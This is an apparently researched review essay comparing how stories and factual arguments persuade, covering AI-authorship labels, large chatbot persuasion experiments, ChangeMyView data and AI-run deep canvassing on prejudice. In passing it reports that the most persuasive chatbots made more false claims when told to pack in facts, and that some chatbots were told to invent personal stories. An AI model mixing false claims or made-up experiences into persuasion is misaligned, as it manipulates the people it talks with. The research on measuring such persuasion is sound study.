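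Telling readers that an AI wrote a story affects their absorption more consistently than having an AI write it. In *Creative Artificial Intelligence and Narrative Transportation*, Messingschlager and Appel (2022) gave people identical human-written stories and told some of them that an AI was the author. In two experiments, the AI label made the stories less absorbing, by d = 0.45 and 0.44. That is about twice the difference that Appel and colleagues later found between stories by students and stories by ChatGPT. Both experiments took place before ChatGPT's release, so most participants had probably never knowingly read AI fiction.

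The AI label mattered less for science fiction than for stories set in the present day, as Messingschlager and Appel had predicted. One possible reason is that readers expect AI to write better about technology than about family conflict.

Labels also had this kind of effect in the experiments that varied the true author. In Chu and Liu's research, an AI label made stories less absorbing, increased readers' objections and reduced their agreement with the beliefs that the stories supported. Sears and Weisberg's readers rated stories as better and more absorbing when they thought a person had written them. The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026) reports that AI stories with a false human label got the highest ratings, so readers can evidently like an AI's writing even if they dislike the idea that an AI wrote it.

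The most thorough attempt to remove this penalty failed. *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes 16 experiments that Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans ran with 27,491 participants over about two years. They tried poems and prose, first-person and third-person narrators, and stories about humans, aliens, animals and robots. None of these variations consistently reduced the penalty, which casts some doubt on the idea that AI labels do little harm to science fiction.

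The researchers also asked some participants to judge coherence and logic instead of artistic merit, had others first read an article about how capable AI is, and gave the program a name and a gender. The penalty remained despite these changes. It was just as large when readers heard that a human author had used AI as a tool, even though some of the stories in that test were award-winning ones written by people. This matters for writers, many of whom may use a chatbot for part of their work.

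In these experiments, the best statistical explanation for the lower ratings was that readers found AI writing less authentic. Authenticity here must mean more than factual truth, because novels can move readers who know the characters are invented, and Green and Brock found that calling their story fact or fiction made no difference to its effect on beliefs. If Priya learns that a novelist made up Dan, she may still feel that someone who understands late shifts is telling her what they are like, but if ChatGPT made him up, she may doubt that a person is telling her anything.

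However, Raj and colleagues measured opinions of the writing, not changes in belief. Chu and Liu's measure of beliefs is the best evidence on whether an AI label also makes a story less persuasive.

Some readers will suspect that an AI wrote a story even when it has no label. Among Appel and colleagues' readers, those who suspected this more strongly had also found their story less absorbing (r = −0.18). This suspicion probably did not cause the lower absorption, since the researchers asked about absorption before they mentioned AI. Some people may have found a story flat and then concluded that an AI wrote it.

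### Does a label cost a story more than an argument?

An AI label might well weaken a story more than an argument. If Priya reads that one worker in five finishes after the last bus, she can check the figure or compare it with her own ward, and it is just as true if an AI wrote it. The story of Dan's walk home contains nothing she can check. It persuades by making her care, and she may care less if she thinks nobody vouches for it.

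The best evidence on arguments is *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, by Gallegos and colleagues, who showed people the same AI-written arguments about public policy with different labels. The arguments moved people's views by an average of 9.7 points out of 100. They were about 1 point less persuasive with an AI label than with a label naming a human expert, with an interval from 2.9 points less to 0.8 points more. They were 0.1 points more persuasive with an AI label than with no label, and the interval ruled out a loss of more than about 1.7 points. The comparison with no label is the better guide to the effect of a labelling law, because human texts would normally carry no label.

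When Gallegos and colleagues excluded participants who did not believe the label, the gap between the AI and human labels grew to 1.8 points and just missed significance. Older participants responded about 3 points worse to the AI label than to the human one. Gallegos and colleagues tested factual, evidence-based messages, and they suggest that labels could reduce persuasion more when messages are written in a personal style.

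AI labels seem to hurt stories more than arguments. In Chu and Liu's research, an AI label reduced belief in what a story implied, but Gallegos and colleagues found that a label had no clear effect on how persuasive arguments were. The two studies differed in more than the form of the message, though. Gallegos and colleagues chose policies on which people had weak opinions, and their label described the author as an expert AI model trained in US policy. The word "expert" may have kept the label from weakening the arguments, as a plain "written by AI" might have done.

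Labels can also affect how people judge arguments. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* describes research by Karinshak and colleagues in which people rated AI-written pro-vaccination messages above real ones from the CDC, the US public health agency, but preferred the CDC's once they knew the sources. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* reports that in research by Ji and Zhang, an AI label made texts correcting health misinformation less persuasive, but strong arguments partly offset this effect.

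A fair test would put the same labels on stories and arguments within one experiment. *AI vs. Human Voices* (2024) comes close to this by comparing a human voice with an AI voice, each debunking myths about COVID-19 vaccination in a narrative or a non-narrative message. The human voice changed attitudes more, and its advantage was larger for the narrative. Differences in how credible the two voices seemed did not explain this. But unlike a label, an AI voice can also sound flat or stress the wrong word, which may harm a story more than a list of facts.

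*Persuasiveness of arguments with AI-source labels* (Teigen, Madsen and colleagues, 2024) tested labels on written messages. GPT-4 wrote all the messages, which were about 100 words long and covered health, finance and politics. Half told one person's story and half gave statistics. In the health story, a teacher called Maria keeps missing work because of stomach trouble until her doctor prescribes Celunova, a drug the researchers invented so that nobody would already have an opinion of it. The researchers randomly assigned 199 people to one of eight combinations of label and message type.

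Participants did not say whether they themselves were persuaded. They read a conversation in which a woman called Diane shows the message to her friend Robert, and they estimated on a scale from 0 to 100 how likely Robert was to take the drug. Stories and statistics together, the averages were:

| Subject | Average UK citizen | AI | Human expert | AI trained on the subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
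| Health | 71 | 56 | 77 | 57 |
| Finance | 63 | 50 | 69 | 55 |
| Politics | 66 | 55 | 73 | 62 |

On all three subjects, people thought a message would be less persuasive if its stated author was an AI. Describing the AI as specially trained did not significantly help. This makes it a little less likely that the word "expert" explains why labels had no effect in Gallegos and colleagues' experiment.

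These gaps of 11 to 20 points are far larger than the 1-point gap Gallegos and colleagues found, most likely because Teigen and colleagues asked about someone else. People may believe that others distrust AI yet still be swayed by it themselves, so the answers may reflect AI's reputation more than its influence.

Participants also expected the statistics to be more persuasive than the stories, but this is weak evidence about stories in general, because a pilot test had already shown that these particular statistical messages were stronger. Teigen and colleagues found no significant sign that the AI label lowered scores more for stories than for statistics in health (p = 0.31) or finance (p = 0.14). For politics, the effect of the label did depend on the type of message (p = 0.013). When the stated author was an AI trained on political data, the statistics scored 74 and the story 47. The gap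 was not significant under any of the other three labels.

The apparent extra harm to stories from an AI label does not fit well with the idea that people turn away from a political story because a machine wrote it, since the plain AI label did not have the same effect. Chance is a reasonable alternative explanation because each of the eight groups had only about 25 people. With a standard deviation of about 24 points, an estimate of the extra harm to stories from any one pair of labels would have a margin of error of roughly 19 points either way. Reliably detecting an extra loss of 3 points would take about 2,200 people in each of four groups (a story or an argument, with an AI or a human label).

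## Do chatbots persuade more with stories or with facts?

In the largest experiments comparing persuasion strategies for chatbots, instructing the chatbot to use facts and evidence worked best. Instructing it to tell stories worked no better than simply asking it to be persuasive.

### Eight instructions

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports three experiments run between December 2024 and May 2025. They covered 19 language models and 707 political issues, with 76,977 UK participants, counting people again if they joined more than one experiment. Some of the same researchers also ran the petition experiments, which are separate.

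Participants first rated their agreement with statements about one issue on a scale of 0 to 100 and explained their view in writing. Most then talked for two to ten turns with a chatbot that argued for a fixed position on that issue. The average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. The control group had no persuasive conversation. Everyone then answered the attitude questions again.

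In each persuasive conversation, the chatbot received one of eight instructions at random. The table compares each instruction with the basic one, which was simply to be as persuasive as possible. The last column gives the average number of fact-checkable claims per conversation in the third experiment.

| Strategy | Instruction to the chatbot | Effect compared with basic (points) | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|
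| Information | Present many facts and much evidence | +2.29 | 21.8 |
| Free choice | Use any or none of the other strategies | +1.37 | 12.4 |
| Debate | Combine techniques from debates in the UK Parliament | +1.26 | 12.8 |
| Norms | Show that other people agree | +0.04 | 12.0 |
| Basic | Be as persuasive as possible | 0 | 4.3 |
| Storytelling | Share personal experiences and build compelling narratives | −0.02 | 6.9 |
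| Moral reframing | Connect the position to the person's own moral values | −0.78 | 2.1 |
| Deep canvassing | Draw out the person's views before arguing | −1.53 | 2.4 |

Suppose Priya tells the chatbot that the council can't afford a night bus. If the chatbot has been instructed to use information, it might answer that the service would cost each household £6 a year and that one worker in five finishes after the last bus. If it has been instructed to use storytelling, it might tell her about Dan's walk home.

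### How well did storytelling do?

People who talked with a chatbot given the information instruction ended up 10.60 points closer to its position than the control group. With the basic instruction, the difference was 8.34 points, so the information instruction was 27% more persuasive. The 95% interval for its advantage is 1.84 to 2.75 points.

Storytelling scored 0.02 points below the basic instruction, with a standard error of 0.23 and a 95% interval from about −0.47 to 0.43. Most experiments on human-written stories were too small to detect a 3-point difference, but this experiment was large enough to make even a half-point advantage for storytelling unlikely.

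The storytelling chatbots moved attitudes by about 8 points compared with the control group, similar to the 7 to 10 points typical of human-written stories compared with no message. But a chatbot with no particular strategy was just as persuasive, and the information chatbots moved attitudes about 2.3 points more than the storytelling ones.

The overall zero may hide some variation. The first experiment had two rounds of conversation, so there are four separate estimates of how storytelling compared with the basic instruction:

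- −0.64 points in the first round, with 13 models and ten issues
- +0.75 in the second round, with GPT-4o alone and hundreds of issues
- +0.32 in the second experiment, mostly with versions of Meta's Llama
- −0.80 in the third experiment, with two versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok-3.

Each interval includes zero, but the four estimates differ by slightly more than chance would usually produce (p is about 0.03), so the storytelling instruction may have helped a little in some settings and hurt in others. Allowing for this widens the overall interval to roughly −0.8 to 0.7, but storytelling is still much less persuasive than information.

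There is no sign here that stronger models tell more persuasive stories. The estimate for storytelling was negative both in the first round, which included some very small models, and in the third experiment, which used some of the most advanced models then available.

The free-choice instruction described all the other strategies and let the chatbot decide which to use, so the chatbot could have combined facts with stories. Free choice was about 0.9 points less persuasive than the information instruction. This is only weak evidence against combining facts with stories, because the researchers did not control which strategies the chatbot chose. A better test would compare the information instruction with the same instruction plus a request for one anecdote.

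### Counting the facts

To find out why the information instruction worked, Hackenburg and colleagues measured information density, the number of fact-checkable claims the AI made in a conversation. For example, "A night service would cost each household about £6 a year" counts, but "No one should lose a job over a bus timetable" doesn't, because no record could show it to be true or false.

GPT-4o counted 466,769 claims in about 91,000 conversations. Two professional fact-checkers also counted the claims in 198 messages, and their average counts correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.87.

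The researchers then averaged the number of claims and the final attitude for each strategy in each round of conversations. Strategies that produced more claims tended to be more persuasive, with a correlation of 0.77. The interval runs from 0.09 to 0.99, so the true relationship could be anywhere from very weak to almost perfect. It is this wide, despite the tens of thousands of conversations, because the researchers compared only eight strategies.

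The researchers also estimated that persuasion rose by 0.30 points for each extra claim (interval 0.23 to 0.38).

If the slope reflected cause and effect, it would put a price on leaving out facts to make room for a story. Suppose a chatbot would normally make 12 claims to Priya about costs, shift patterns and taxi fares. If it spends most of the conversation on Dan and makes only two, the loss is

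10 claims × 0.30 points = 3 points.

Using the ends of the interval, the loss would be between 2.3 and 3.8 points. Dan's story would have to add about 3 points to offset this loss. On average, human-written stories have beaten competent arguments by at most 3 points.

The same calculation comes close to the actual gaps between the information and storytelling instructions:

| Conversations | Extra claims with information | Advantage predicted by the slope | Actual advantage |
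|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, first round | 6.4 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| First experiment, second round | 5.8 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| Second experiment | 5.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Third experiment | 14.9 | 4.5 | 3.6 |

The researchers estimated the slope from these same conversations, so this is not an independent test. Still, it suggests that storytelling was less persuasive than information by about as much as expected from its smaller number of facts. Any extra effect of the stories was probably small.

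The storytelling chatbots, though, made slightly more claims than those given the basic instruction in every round, and in the third experiment they made 6.9 compared with 4.3. Their conversations must have mixed stories with information, so the experiments did not compare pure stories with pure arguments. In the third experiment, the slope implies that the extra claims should have made storytelling about 0.8 points more persuasive than the basic instruction, but it was 0.8 points less persuasive.

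### Do extra facts cause the extra persuasion?

Hackenburg and colleagues randomized the chatbot's instructions, so they can conclude that instructing it to give information led it to make more claims and changed people's attitudes more. They did not randomize the number of claims, so they can't conclude that the additional claims caused the additional attitude change. The same instruction may also have made the chatbot sound more confident, write more or choose better arguments, and any of these could have changed minds.

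The norms instruction, which asked the chatbot to show that other people agreed, is the clearest exception to the pattern. In the third experiment it produced 11.95 claims per conversation, against 4.33 for the basic instruction. At 0.30 points per claim, it should have been about 2.3 points more persuasive than the basic instruction, but it was 0.91 points less persuasive, with an interval from −1.82 to 0.00. The debate instruction produced 12.77 claims, only slightly more than the norms instruction, yet it was 1.16 points more persuasive than the basic one.

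So the kind of claim probably matters, as well as how many claims the chatbot makes. If it tells Priya that most people in town support the night bus, she learns something she could check, but that doesn't address her worry about the cost.

Another result suggests that persuasion depends on more than the number of claims. In the second experiment, the researchers trained a program to predict how persuasive a reply would be. At each turn, a chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and the program chose the one it scored highest. With the Llama models, this raised persuasion by 2.32 points but added only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, the added claims explain about 0.35 points of the gain. The rest must come from other qualities of the chosen replies, perhaps clearer wording or a closer fit to what the person had just said.

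Across all the conditions in the three experiments, information density explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effects. Among models that companies had trained for public use, such as GPT-4o, it explained 75%. Both figures are high for a simple count, but they are based on correlations and do not show that adding a fact to a given conversation would make it more persuasive.

The researchers also asked participants how far they agreed with the statement "I feel like I learned a lot". Strategies that scored higher on this were also more persuasive, with a correlation of 0.90. This result doesn't depend on GPT-4o having counted the claims correctly. But it doesn't show whether feeling informed persuaded people, because people who have changed their minds may conclude that they learned something. Feelings of learning can also mislead, as they did in Alavi and colleagues' story game.

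Facts might also persuade without anyone weighing them, because a chatbot that produces 20 figures in nine minutes may seem to know what it is talking about. The instruction to give information lowered the share of accurate claims from the most persuasive models, so some of the claims that accompanied greater persuasion were false.

A direct test would vary only the number of facts in the conversation. Lin and colleagues (*Nature*, 2025) came close to this by forbidding a chatbot to use facts and evidence. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) report in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* that this work covered three elections, 12 models and 27 persuasion strategies. They cite it, along with the *Science* experiments, as evidence that information makes chatbots more persuasive.

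But Chen and colleagues point out that a ban on facts may make a chatbot worse in other ways. If Priya asks what the night bus would cost and the chatbot avoids the question, she may stop trusting it. The ban would then reduce persuasion even if unrequested figures do little to change minds.

### Newer models gave a different result

Chen and colleagues also tested the information instruction themselves. In August and November 2025 they recruited 19,145 people for two experiments with seven newer models. The chatbots argued about two American issues, raising the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour and letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees that states charge their residents. Some chatbots received a plain instruction to persuade, and others received an information instruction, which in the August experiment was the same as the one in the *Science* experiments.

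Overall, the information instruction gave no advantage. On immigration in August, for example, it raised the share of people who took the chatbot's side by 19.6 percentage points, compared with 21.0 for the plain instruction. On the minimum wage the figures were 13.9 and 13.3. (These are changes in the share of people who agreed, not shifts on a 100-point scale.)

The averages hide large differences between models:

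| Model | Plain instruction | Information instruction | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 (August) | 18.5 | 19.2 | +0.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (August) | 16.4 | 18.2 | +1.8 |
| Grok 4 (August) | 14.8 | 15.6 | +0.8 |
| GPT-4.1 (August) | 17.1 | 12.7 | −4.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (November) | 17.4 | 20.3 | +2.9 |
| Grok 4 (November) | 10.4 | 13.7 | +3.3 |
| Gemini 3 (November) | 15.9 | 13.6 | −2.3 |
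| GPT-5 (November) | 20.4 | 11.0 | −9.4 |

Each difference in August had a margin of error of about 3 points, so the three gains could be due to chance, but GPT-4.1's loss probably isn't. The November estimates are less certain, with standard errors of 2.3 to 5.4 points on the individual effects. GPT-5's loss stands out because it is large and GPT-4.1 had already shown a similar one.

The losses are surprising because the information instruction had worked well for earlier OpenAI models. In the third *Science* experiment, GPT-4.5 moved attitudes by 15.5 points with the information instruction and 10.5 with the others. Chen and colleagues think the difference between models is one likely reason their results disagree with the earlier ones.

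The choice of issues could be another explanation. Many Americans have heard the main facts about the minimum wage for years, whereas participants in the *Science* experiments probably knew little about many of the 707 issues. A new fact should change more minds than a familiar one. Neither group of researchers tested this explanation.

Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate 4,790 of the conversations from 1 to 5 on ten strategies. Conversations with more sources and numbers were no more persuasive than others. Each extra point for this strategy was associated with an attitude change of only 0.007 on a five-point scale, and the interval included zero. An extra point for urging the person to act, for example by signing a petition, was associated with a change of 0.379. GPT-5 urged action unusually often when given the plain instruction, and it was also more persuasive with that instruction.

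These are only correlations. A chatbot may suggest signing a petition only after the person has started to agree, so the suggestion could be a result of persuasion rather than its cause. The researchers give a similar warning.

No chatbot in these two experiments was told to tell stories, and storytelling was not among the ten strategies. The results therefore weaken the claim that facts always work best, without showing that stories would work better. They also make it less certain that leaving out ten claims reduces persuasion by 3 points. Replacing some of GPT-5's evidence with something else might not make it less persuasive, but nobody has tested whether a story would be a good replacement.

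### Was the test fair to stories?

The *Science* experiments are a good guide for a campaign deciding how to instruct its chatbot, but for several reasons they are less useful for judging how well AI stories can persuade.

First, stories are awkward to tell in a short chat. In the similar conversations of Chen and colleagues, the chatbots wrote a median of 614 words in August, or about 90 words a turn if spread evenly over the median of seven turns. A story told this way stops every few sentences for a reply. Priya has to type something just as Dan reaches the square, and she may go back to asking about the cost. If stories persuade by absorbing people, these interruptions should weaken a story more than a list of facts.

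Nobody in the *Science* experiments read a complete AI story written and edited in advance. Some participants read a 200-word message instead of having a conversation, but the researchers did not randomly assign strategies to those messages. Printed stories of under 400 words have shown almost no advantage over other health messages, so a complete story of that length might not have done well.

The questions before the conversation may also have put stories at a disadvantage. Participants had just rated their views on the issue and explained them in writing, so they knew their opinions were being studied. A story was then unlikely to make them forget that there was anything to judge.

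A chatbot is also an odd narrator for the personal experiences that the storytelling instruction asked for, because it has none of its own. It can invent an experience or tell someone else's, but the consent form had warned participants that they might be talking with an AI. In earlier experiments, people found a story less absorbing when they thought an AI had written it. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that storytelling and deep canvassing may work less well for AI because people see it as less empathic than a human.

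It is also unclear how good the stories were. To check whether the chatbots had followed their instructions, the researchers asked GPT-4o to rate 1,000 conversations for each of the eight strategies. On average, conversations scored highest on the strategy the chatbot had been told to use, so the storytelling chatbots were probably telling stories. But no person checked these ratings, which measured how much storytelling there was, not how good it was. The ChatGPT stories in Chu and Liu's experiments had an advantage because researchers had already worked out the premise.

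The experiments measured agreement with policy statements, which may also have favoured facts. Zebregs and colleagues found that stories are better at changing intentions, but Shen and colleagues did not. If stories do have that advantage, a storytelling chatbot might have been better at getting Priya to plan to attend the council meeting than one that used facts.

Storytelling was less effective than information when these models used it in these conversations, but Hackenburg and colleagues say their results do not show that it is less effective in general. Some of the objections above apply to every strategy, since each was only an instruction and each chatbot had the same few minutes. But the information instruction suits a language model especially well, because a model can produce dozens of relevant claims almost instantly and has no personal experiences to tell stories about.

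### When people tell the stories

Human narrators, unlike chatbots, have lives to draw on, and the Reddit forum ChangeMyView holds a large collection of their arguments. Someone posts an opinion and invites others to argue against it. If a comment changes the poster's mind, the poster replies with a delta (∆) and usually explains why.

In *ARGUS*, Nabhani, Pianzola and colleagues (2026) analysed 963,253 comments from 2013 to 2015, before chatbots could have written them. Seven students judged whether each of 620 posts and comments contained a story. The researchers then used these judgments to train a program that scored how much every comment resembled a story.

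Comments that were more like stories earned more deltas. A story score one standard deviation higher went with 57% higher odds of a delta, after the researchers adjusted for the comment's length, who wrote it and whose view it challenged. Only about 1.1 in every hundred comments earned a delta, so 57% higher odds would mean about 1.7 per hundred.

This result compares stories with the average forum comment, so it may not contradict the *Science* experiments. Most comments on the forum are not carefully argued lists of facts. Many may be questions, jokes or short replies, which rarely contain a story and rarely change anyone's mind. Adjusting for length only partly corrects for this. Stories could therefore do better than the average comment even if well-supported arguments received deltas just as often. Nabhani and colleagues did not measure how many facts each comment contained, so their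 data cannot show whether stories or facts persuade more.

People also choose when to tell a story. One poster argued that "be yourself" is useless advice. A commenter replied that he used to act like the person he thought his dates wanted, until several people told him to be himself and the advice finally made sense. The poster awarded a delta. The story may have helped, but so may the fact that the commenter had benefited from the advice himself. A person without that experience could not have written the comment, and adjusting for an author's general persuasiveness does not account for whether the author has experience of a particular topic.

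The forum has advantages over an experiment, because people wrote by choice about subjects they cared about, and posters said publicly that they had changed their minds. The data therefore show that stories often accompany successful persuasion in ordinary online arguments. To show that the stories caused the persuasion, researchers would have to randomly assign posters to read the same comment with or without the story.

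The result also depends on how researchers measure storytelling. Two earlier analyses of ChangeMyView, one by some of the same researchers, found only a weak link between stories and deltas. Nabhani and colleagues think their method found a stronger link because it scored comments by degree instead of sorting them into stories and non-stories. But even when they sorted comments into those two groups, the odds of a delta were 86% higher for stories, so their story-detection program probably matters too.

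When the researchers examined the features of stories separately, the ones that define a story mattered least. Having clear characters who drive the action was associated with only 3% higher odds of a delta, and having events in a clear order with 6% higher odds. Curiosity, where the comment leaves the reader wanting to know more about something that has already happened, was associated with 82% higher odds. Stories are good at creating curiosity, but an argument can do it too. For instance, it can mention that a nearby town cancelled its night bus and brought it back within a year, and only then explain why.

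## Why did exchanging personal stories seem to work in AI conversations about prejudice?

In deep canvassing, a canvasser and a voter share personal experiences in a long, non-judgmental conversation, often on the voter's doorstep. Campaigners use it to reduce prejudice, and in one large field experiment it worked with stories but had no detectable effect without them. Researchers have since tried the method with AI. In an experiment on attitudes to undocumented immigrants, the AI changed people's attitudes, and it changed them most when it told an immigrant's story. But in the *Science* experiments on political issues, telling a chatbot to use deep canvassing made it less persuasive than just telling it to persuade.

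### Stories on the doorstep

In *Durably reducing transphobia* (2016), David Broockman and Joshua Kalla tested deep canvassing in South Florida with 56 canvassers and 501 voters. In conversations of about ten minutes, canvassers told stories about transgender people and asked voters about a time when others had judged them for being different. Voters' prejudice against transgender people fell by more than Americans' prejudice against gay people fell between 1998 and 2012. But the conversations also included basic information about who transgender people are, among other things, so the experiment could not show whether the stories mattered.

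In *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation*, Kalla and Broockman (2020) tested the role of stories by removing them from some conversations. Before the 2018 US midterm elections, canvassers in Tennessee and California reached 2,374 voters at home, each randomly assigned to one of three types of conversation.

In the full version, the canvasser asked the voter's opinion on a policy about unauthorized immigrants. The two then exchanged stories about immigrants they knew and about a time when someone had shown them compassion. The canvasser did not criticise anything the voter said, however hostile. Afterwards the canvasser corrected common misconceptions and gave arguments for more welcoming policies. The shortened version left out the stories but kept the corrections and arguments. The control group had a one-minute chat about something else.

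Voters later answered online surveys that seemed unrelated to the visit. The table gives the average effects across all the surveys, in standard deviations.

| Comparison | Support for inclusive policies | Reduction in prejudice |
|---|---|---|
| Full version against unrelated chat | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Full version against shortened version | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Shortened version against unrelated chat | No detectable effect | No detectable effect |

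An effect of 0.09 is about 2 points on a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25. The averages include people who opened the door and then declined to talk, and only about 70% of those reached for the full version finished the conversation, so the effect on people who took part was larger. The arguments may also have had a small effect. The first row is higher than the second by about 0.03 for policy and 0.02 for prejudice, differences too small for the experiment to distinguish from zero.

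This is rare randomized evidence that adding stories to arguments makes them more persuasive. But the full conversations averaged 11 minutes and the shortened ones 5, and the shortened ones left out much of the listening as well as the stories. Voters may have softened their views because a stranger spent several minutes taking an interest in their lives. To separate the effect of listening from that of stories, the study would have needed some canvassers to listen for just as long without telling stories.

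Kalla and Broockman also tested whether both people need to tell a story. In a second experiment, on prejudice against transgender people, some canvassers only showed and discussed a video of a transgender woman describing how a restaurant manager tried to make her use the men's toilets until other customers stepped in. The video reduced prejudice by 0.09 standard deviations, compared with 0.08 when canvassers and voters told their own stories as well. The difference is too uncertain to show that the two versions worked equally well, but voters evidently didn't have to tell a story for prejudice to fall.

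Later experiments support this. *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?* (Kalla and Broockman, 2023) randomly varied the kinds of story included in the conversations. Hearing about the experiences of people in the other group was enough to reduce prejudice, and the effect was no weaker when voters weren't asked for a similar experience of their own. Kalla told The Assembly, a North Carolina news outlet, that the most important story is the canvasser's own.

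An AI has no personal story to tell. The video suggests that a story about a third person can also work, although a human canvasser still showed and discussed it.

### An AI asks about immigration

In *Deep Canvassing Using AI Reduces Prejudice Toward Undocumented Immigrants*, Costello, Pennycook and colleagues randomly assigned 1,108 US adults to talk with an AI about either immigration or their smartphone preferences. The two conversations had matching structures, so any difference between the groups should come from what they discussed rather than the novelty of chatting with a machine.

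Immediately afterwards, the immigration group was less prejudiced (d = −0.12, or about 3 points on the same 100-point scale) and more supportive of pro-immigration policies (d = 0.14, or about 3.5 points). In an experiment of this size, a simple comparison of averages has a margin of error of about 3 points either way, although adjusting for earlier attitudes can narrow it.

These effects look larger than those of human canvassers, but the experiments are too different to compare directly. The people who talked with the AI had agreed to take part in a study, whereas the canvassers turned up unannounced. The canvassers' effects also had to last at least four days to appear in the first survey.

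The researchers then used a language model to help classify what happened in the conversations. One sequence was the strongest predictor of change in both prejudice and policy support:

1. The AI asked about the person's own experience with immigration.
2. The person said they had none.
3. The AI told a concrete story about an immigrant.

Suppose the AI asks a retired electrician in Ohio whether he has ever known anyone who came to the country without papers. When he says he hasn't, the AI tells him about Rosa, who has cared for an elderly neighbour for nine years and missed her mother's funeral because she could not risk crossing the border. He has just noticed that he knows nobody in Rosa's position, and the story tells him a little about one such person. If the AI had instead told him how much undocumented immigrants pay in tax, the exchange would have been purely informational, and exchanges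 of that kind did not predict change.

The researchers call the sequence a narrative exchange, although only the AI tells a story. This fits the finding that hearing about other people's experiences was enough in door-to-door conversations. The question may still help, either by showing interest in the person or by making them less sure of an opinion they formed without knowing any immigrants.

### Did the stories cause the change?

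The researchers randomly assigned the topic of each conversation, so the experiment shows that the immigration conversation changed attitudes. They did not randomly assign the exchange of stories. Whether it happened depended partly on what people wrote, and people who wrote different things may also have differed in how open they were to persuasion.

The sequence could not happen to anyone who had experience with immigration. Someone with an undocumented friend may already have been sympathetic, with little room to become more so. Someone with strong opinions may have ignored the question and complained about taxes, which could prompt the AI to reply with facts. Informational exchanges would then seem unpersuasive because the AI had them mostly with people who were hard to persuade. Similarly, a drug can look harmful if doctors give it mainly to the sickest patients.

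Suppose, for example, that 50 people have no firm view and move 6 points whatever the AI tells them, while another 50 have firm views and don't move at all. The average shift is 3 points, about the size of the actual effect on prejudice. If the AI tells a story to 40 of the people without firm views but only 10 of the others, those who hear a story move 4.8 points on average and the rest move 1.2. Stories then seem four times as effective as anything else the AI says, even though telling them makes no difference.

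Adjusting for people's earlier attitudes would reduce this problem but not remove it, because two people with the same score can differ in how willing they are to listen. The strongest of several possible predictors may also have ranked first partly by chance. The abstract of an earlier version, *Deep canvassing using AI*, reports almost the same effects on attitudes but does not mention the narrative sequence. The researchers may have found it only when they explored the transcripts later, in which case it needs to be tested on new data.

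### Two experiments on transgender rights

In *Deep canvassing with automated conversational agents*, Offer-Westort, Liu and colleagues (2026) got around the AI's lack of a life story by using other people's experiences. They adapted scripts from the original doorstep research for an automated agent on social media. The agent detected which topic a person had raised and answered with a relevant prewritten message. Some messages gave information and others described someone's experience in the third person.

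The agent reduced prejudice against transgender people when the researchers adjusted for differences between the groups, but people dropped out of the groups at different rates. If the most hostile people leave a conversation about transgender people, the average attitude of those who remain will improve even if nobody changes their mind. The researchers calculated how far dropouts could have distorted the result, and the range of possible effects included zero. The agent also used information as well as stories, so even a firm result would not show which of them worked.

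In *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?* (2026), Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues focused on moral values instead. In November 2024 they assigned 2,877 US adults either to talk with GPT-4o about transgender rights or to have no conversation. Participants had already completed a questionnaire on how much they valued care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The researchers told GPT-4o to fit its case to each person's main values, which they call moral matching. For someone who valued loyalty, it might talk about families who stood by a transgender relative. Its instructions followed the stages of deep canvassing and allowed it to use simulated personal stories.

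After about six exchanges, people felt 4 to 5 points warmer toward transgender people on a 100-point scale. Support for transgender rights rose by about 0.1 standard deviations, and willingness to take actions such as signing a petition rose by about 0.25. The effects had faded a week later. Dropouts were a problem here too, because 12.2% of the conversation group left before the end, compared with 1.5% of the control group. Under the worst-case assumption about who left, only the effect on willingness to act remained above zero.

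GPT-4o did not always follow the instruction to match people's values. It emphasized fairness most in about nine conversations out of ten, even with people who cared more about something else. It used both of a person's top two values in 36% of conversations, one of them in 48% and neither in 16%. When it used both, participants warmed by about 4.8 points more than participants for whom it used neither, after adjusting for values, politics and other characteristics.

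This evidence for moral matching has the same weakness as the evidence for the story sequence. GPT-4o adapted to what people wrote, so a good match may partly reflect how cooperative the participant was. Crabtree and colleagues treat the result as descriptive. Their transcripts suggest that people changed their minds because of shared values, while those of Costello and colleagues suggest it was because of stories. Each group examined a different feature, and neither randomly varied the feature it examined.

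### Why did deep canvassing do worse on political issues?

In the *Science* experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the deep canvassing instruction was about 1.5 points less persuasive than the basic instruction. This looks like a failure of stories because *Based Voters*, a Futurism press account, describes deep canvassing as built on storytelling and empathy.

Much of the apparent conflict comes from the comparison groups. Deep canvassing still moved attitudes by nearly 7 points compared with the control group, which is more than the AI achieved on immigration compared with a conversation about smartphones. Deep canvassing can be much more persuasive than small talk but less persuasive than a chatbot that argues its case. Costello and colleagues didn't compare their stories with a chatbot that argued. Such a chatbot might have done better, since chatbots told simply to persuade changed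 minds about immigrants' college fees in the experiments by Chen and colleagues.

Stories may change feelings about a group more than opinions about policy, which could explain the remaining conflict. This would fit Kalla and Broockman's theory that people resist persuasion because changing their minds would threaten their self-image. Admitting to prejudice is more uncomfortable than changing one's mind about a policy, so a non-judgmental story should have more resistance to overcome when the topic is prejudice. The explanation would also fit *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), in which Democrats and Republicans felt less hostile after talking with a chatbot that represented the other party.

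But both the AI conversations about immigration and the doorstep conversations changed policy support at least as much as prejudice, so a simple divide between feelings and policies cannot explain the difference. The topic might explain it, because a policy about immigrants directly affects a group that people may dislike, whereas many of the 707 political issues did not directly affect such a group. Even that is uncertain, since The Assembly reports that deep canvassing has also raised support for Joe Biden, while Kalla and Broockman mention an experiment on abortion in which canvassers' stories failed to persuade.

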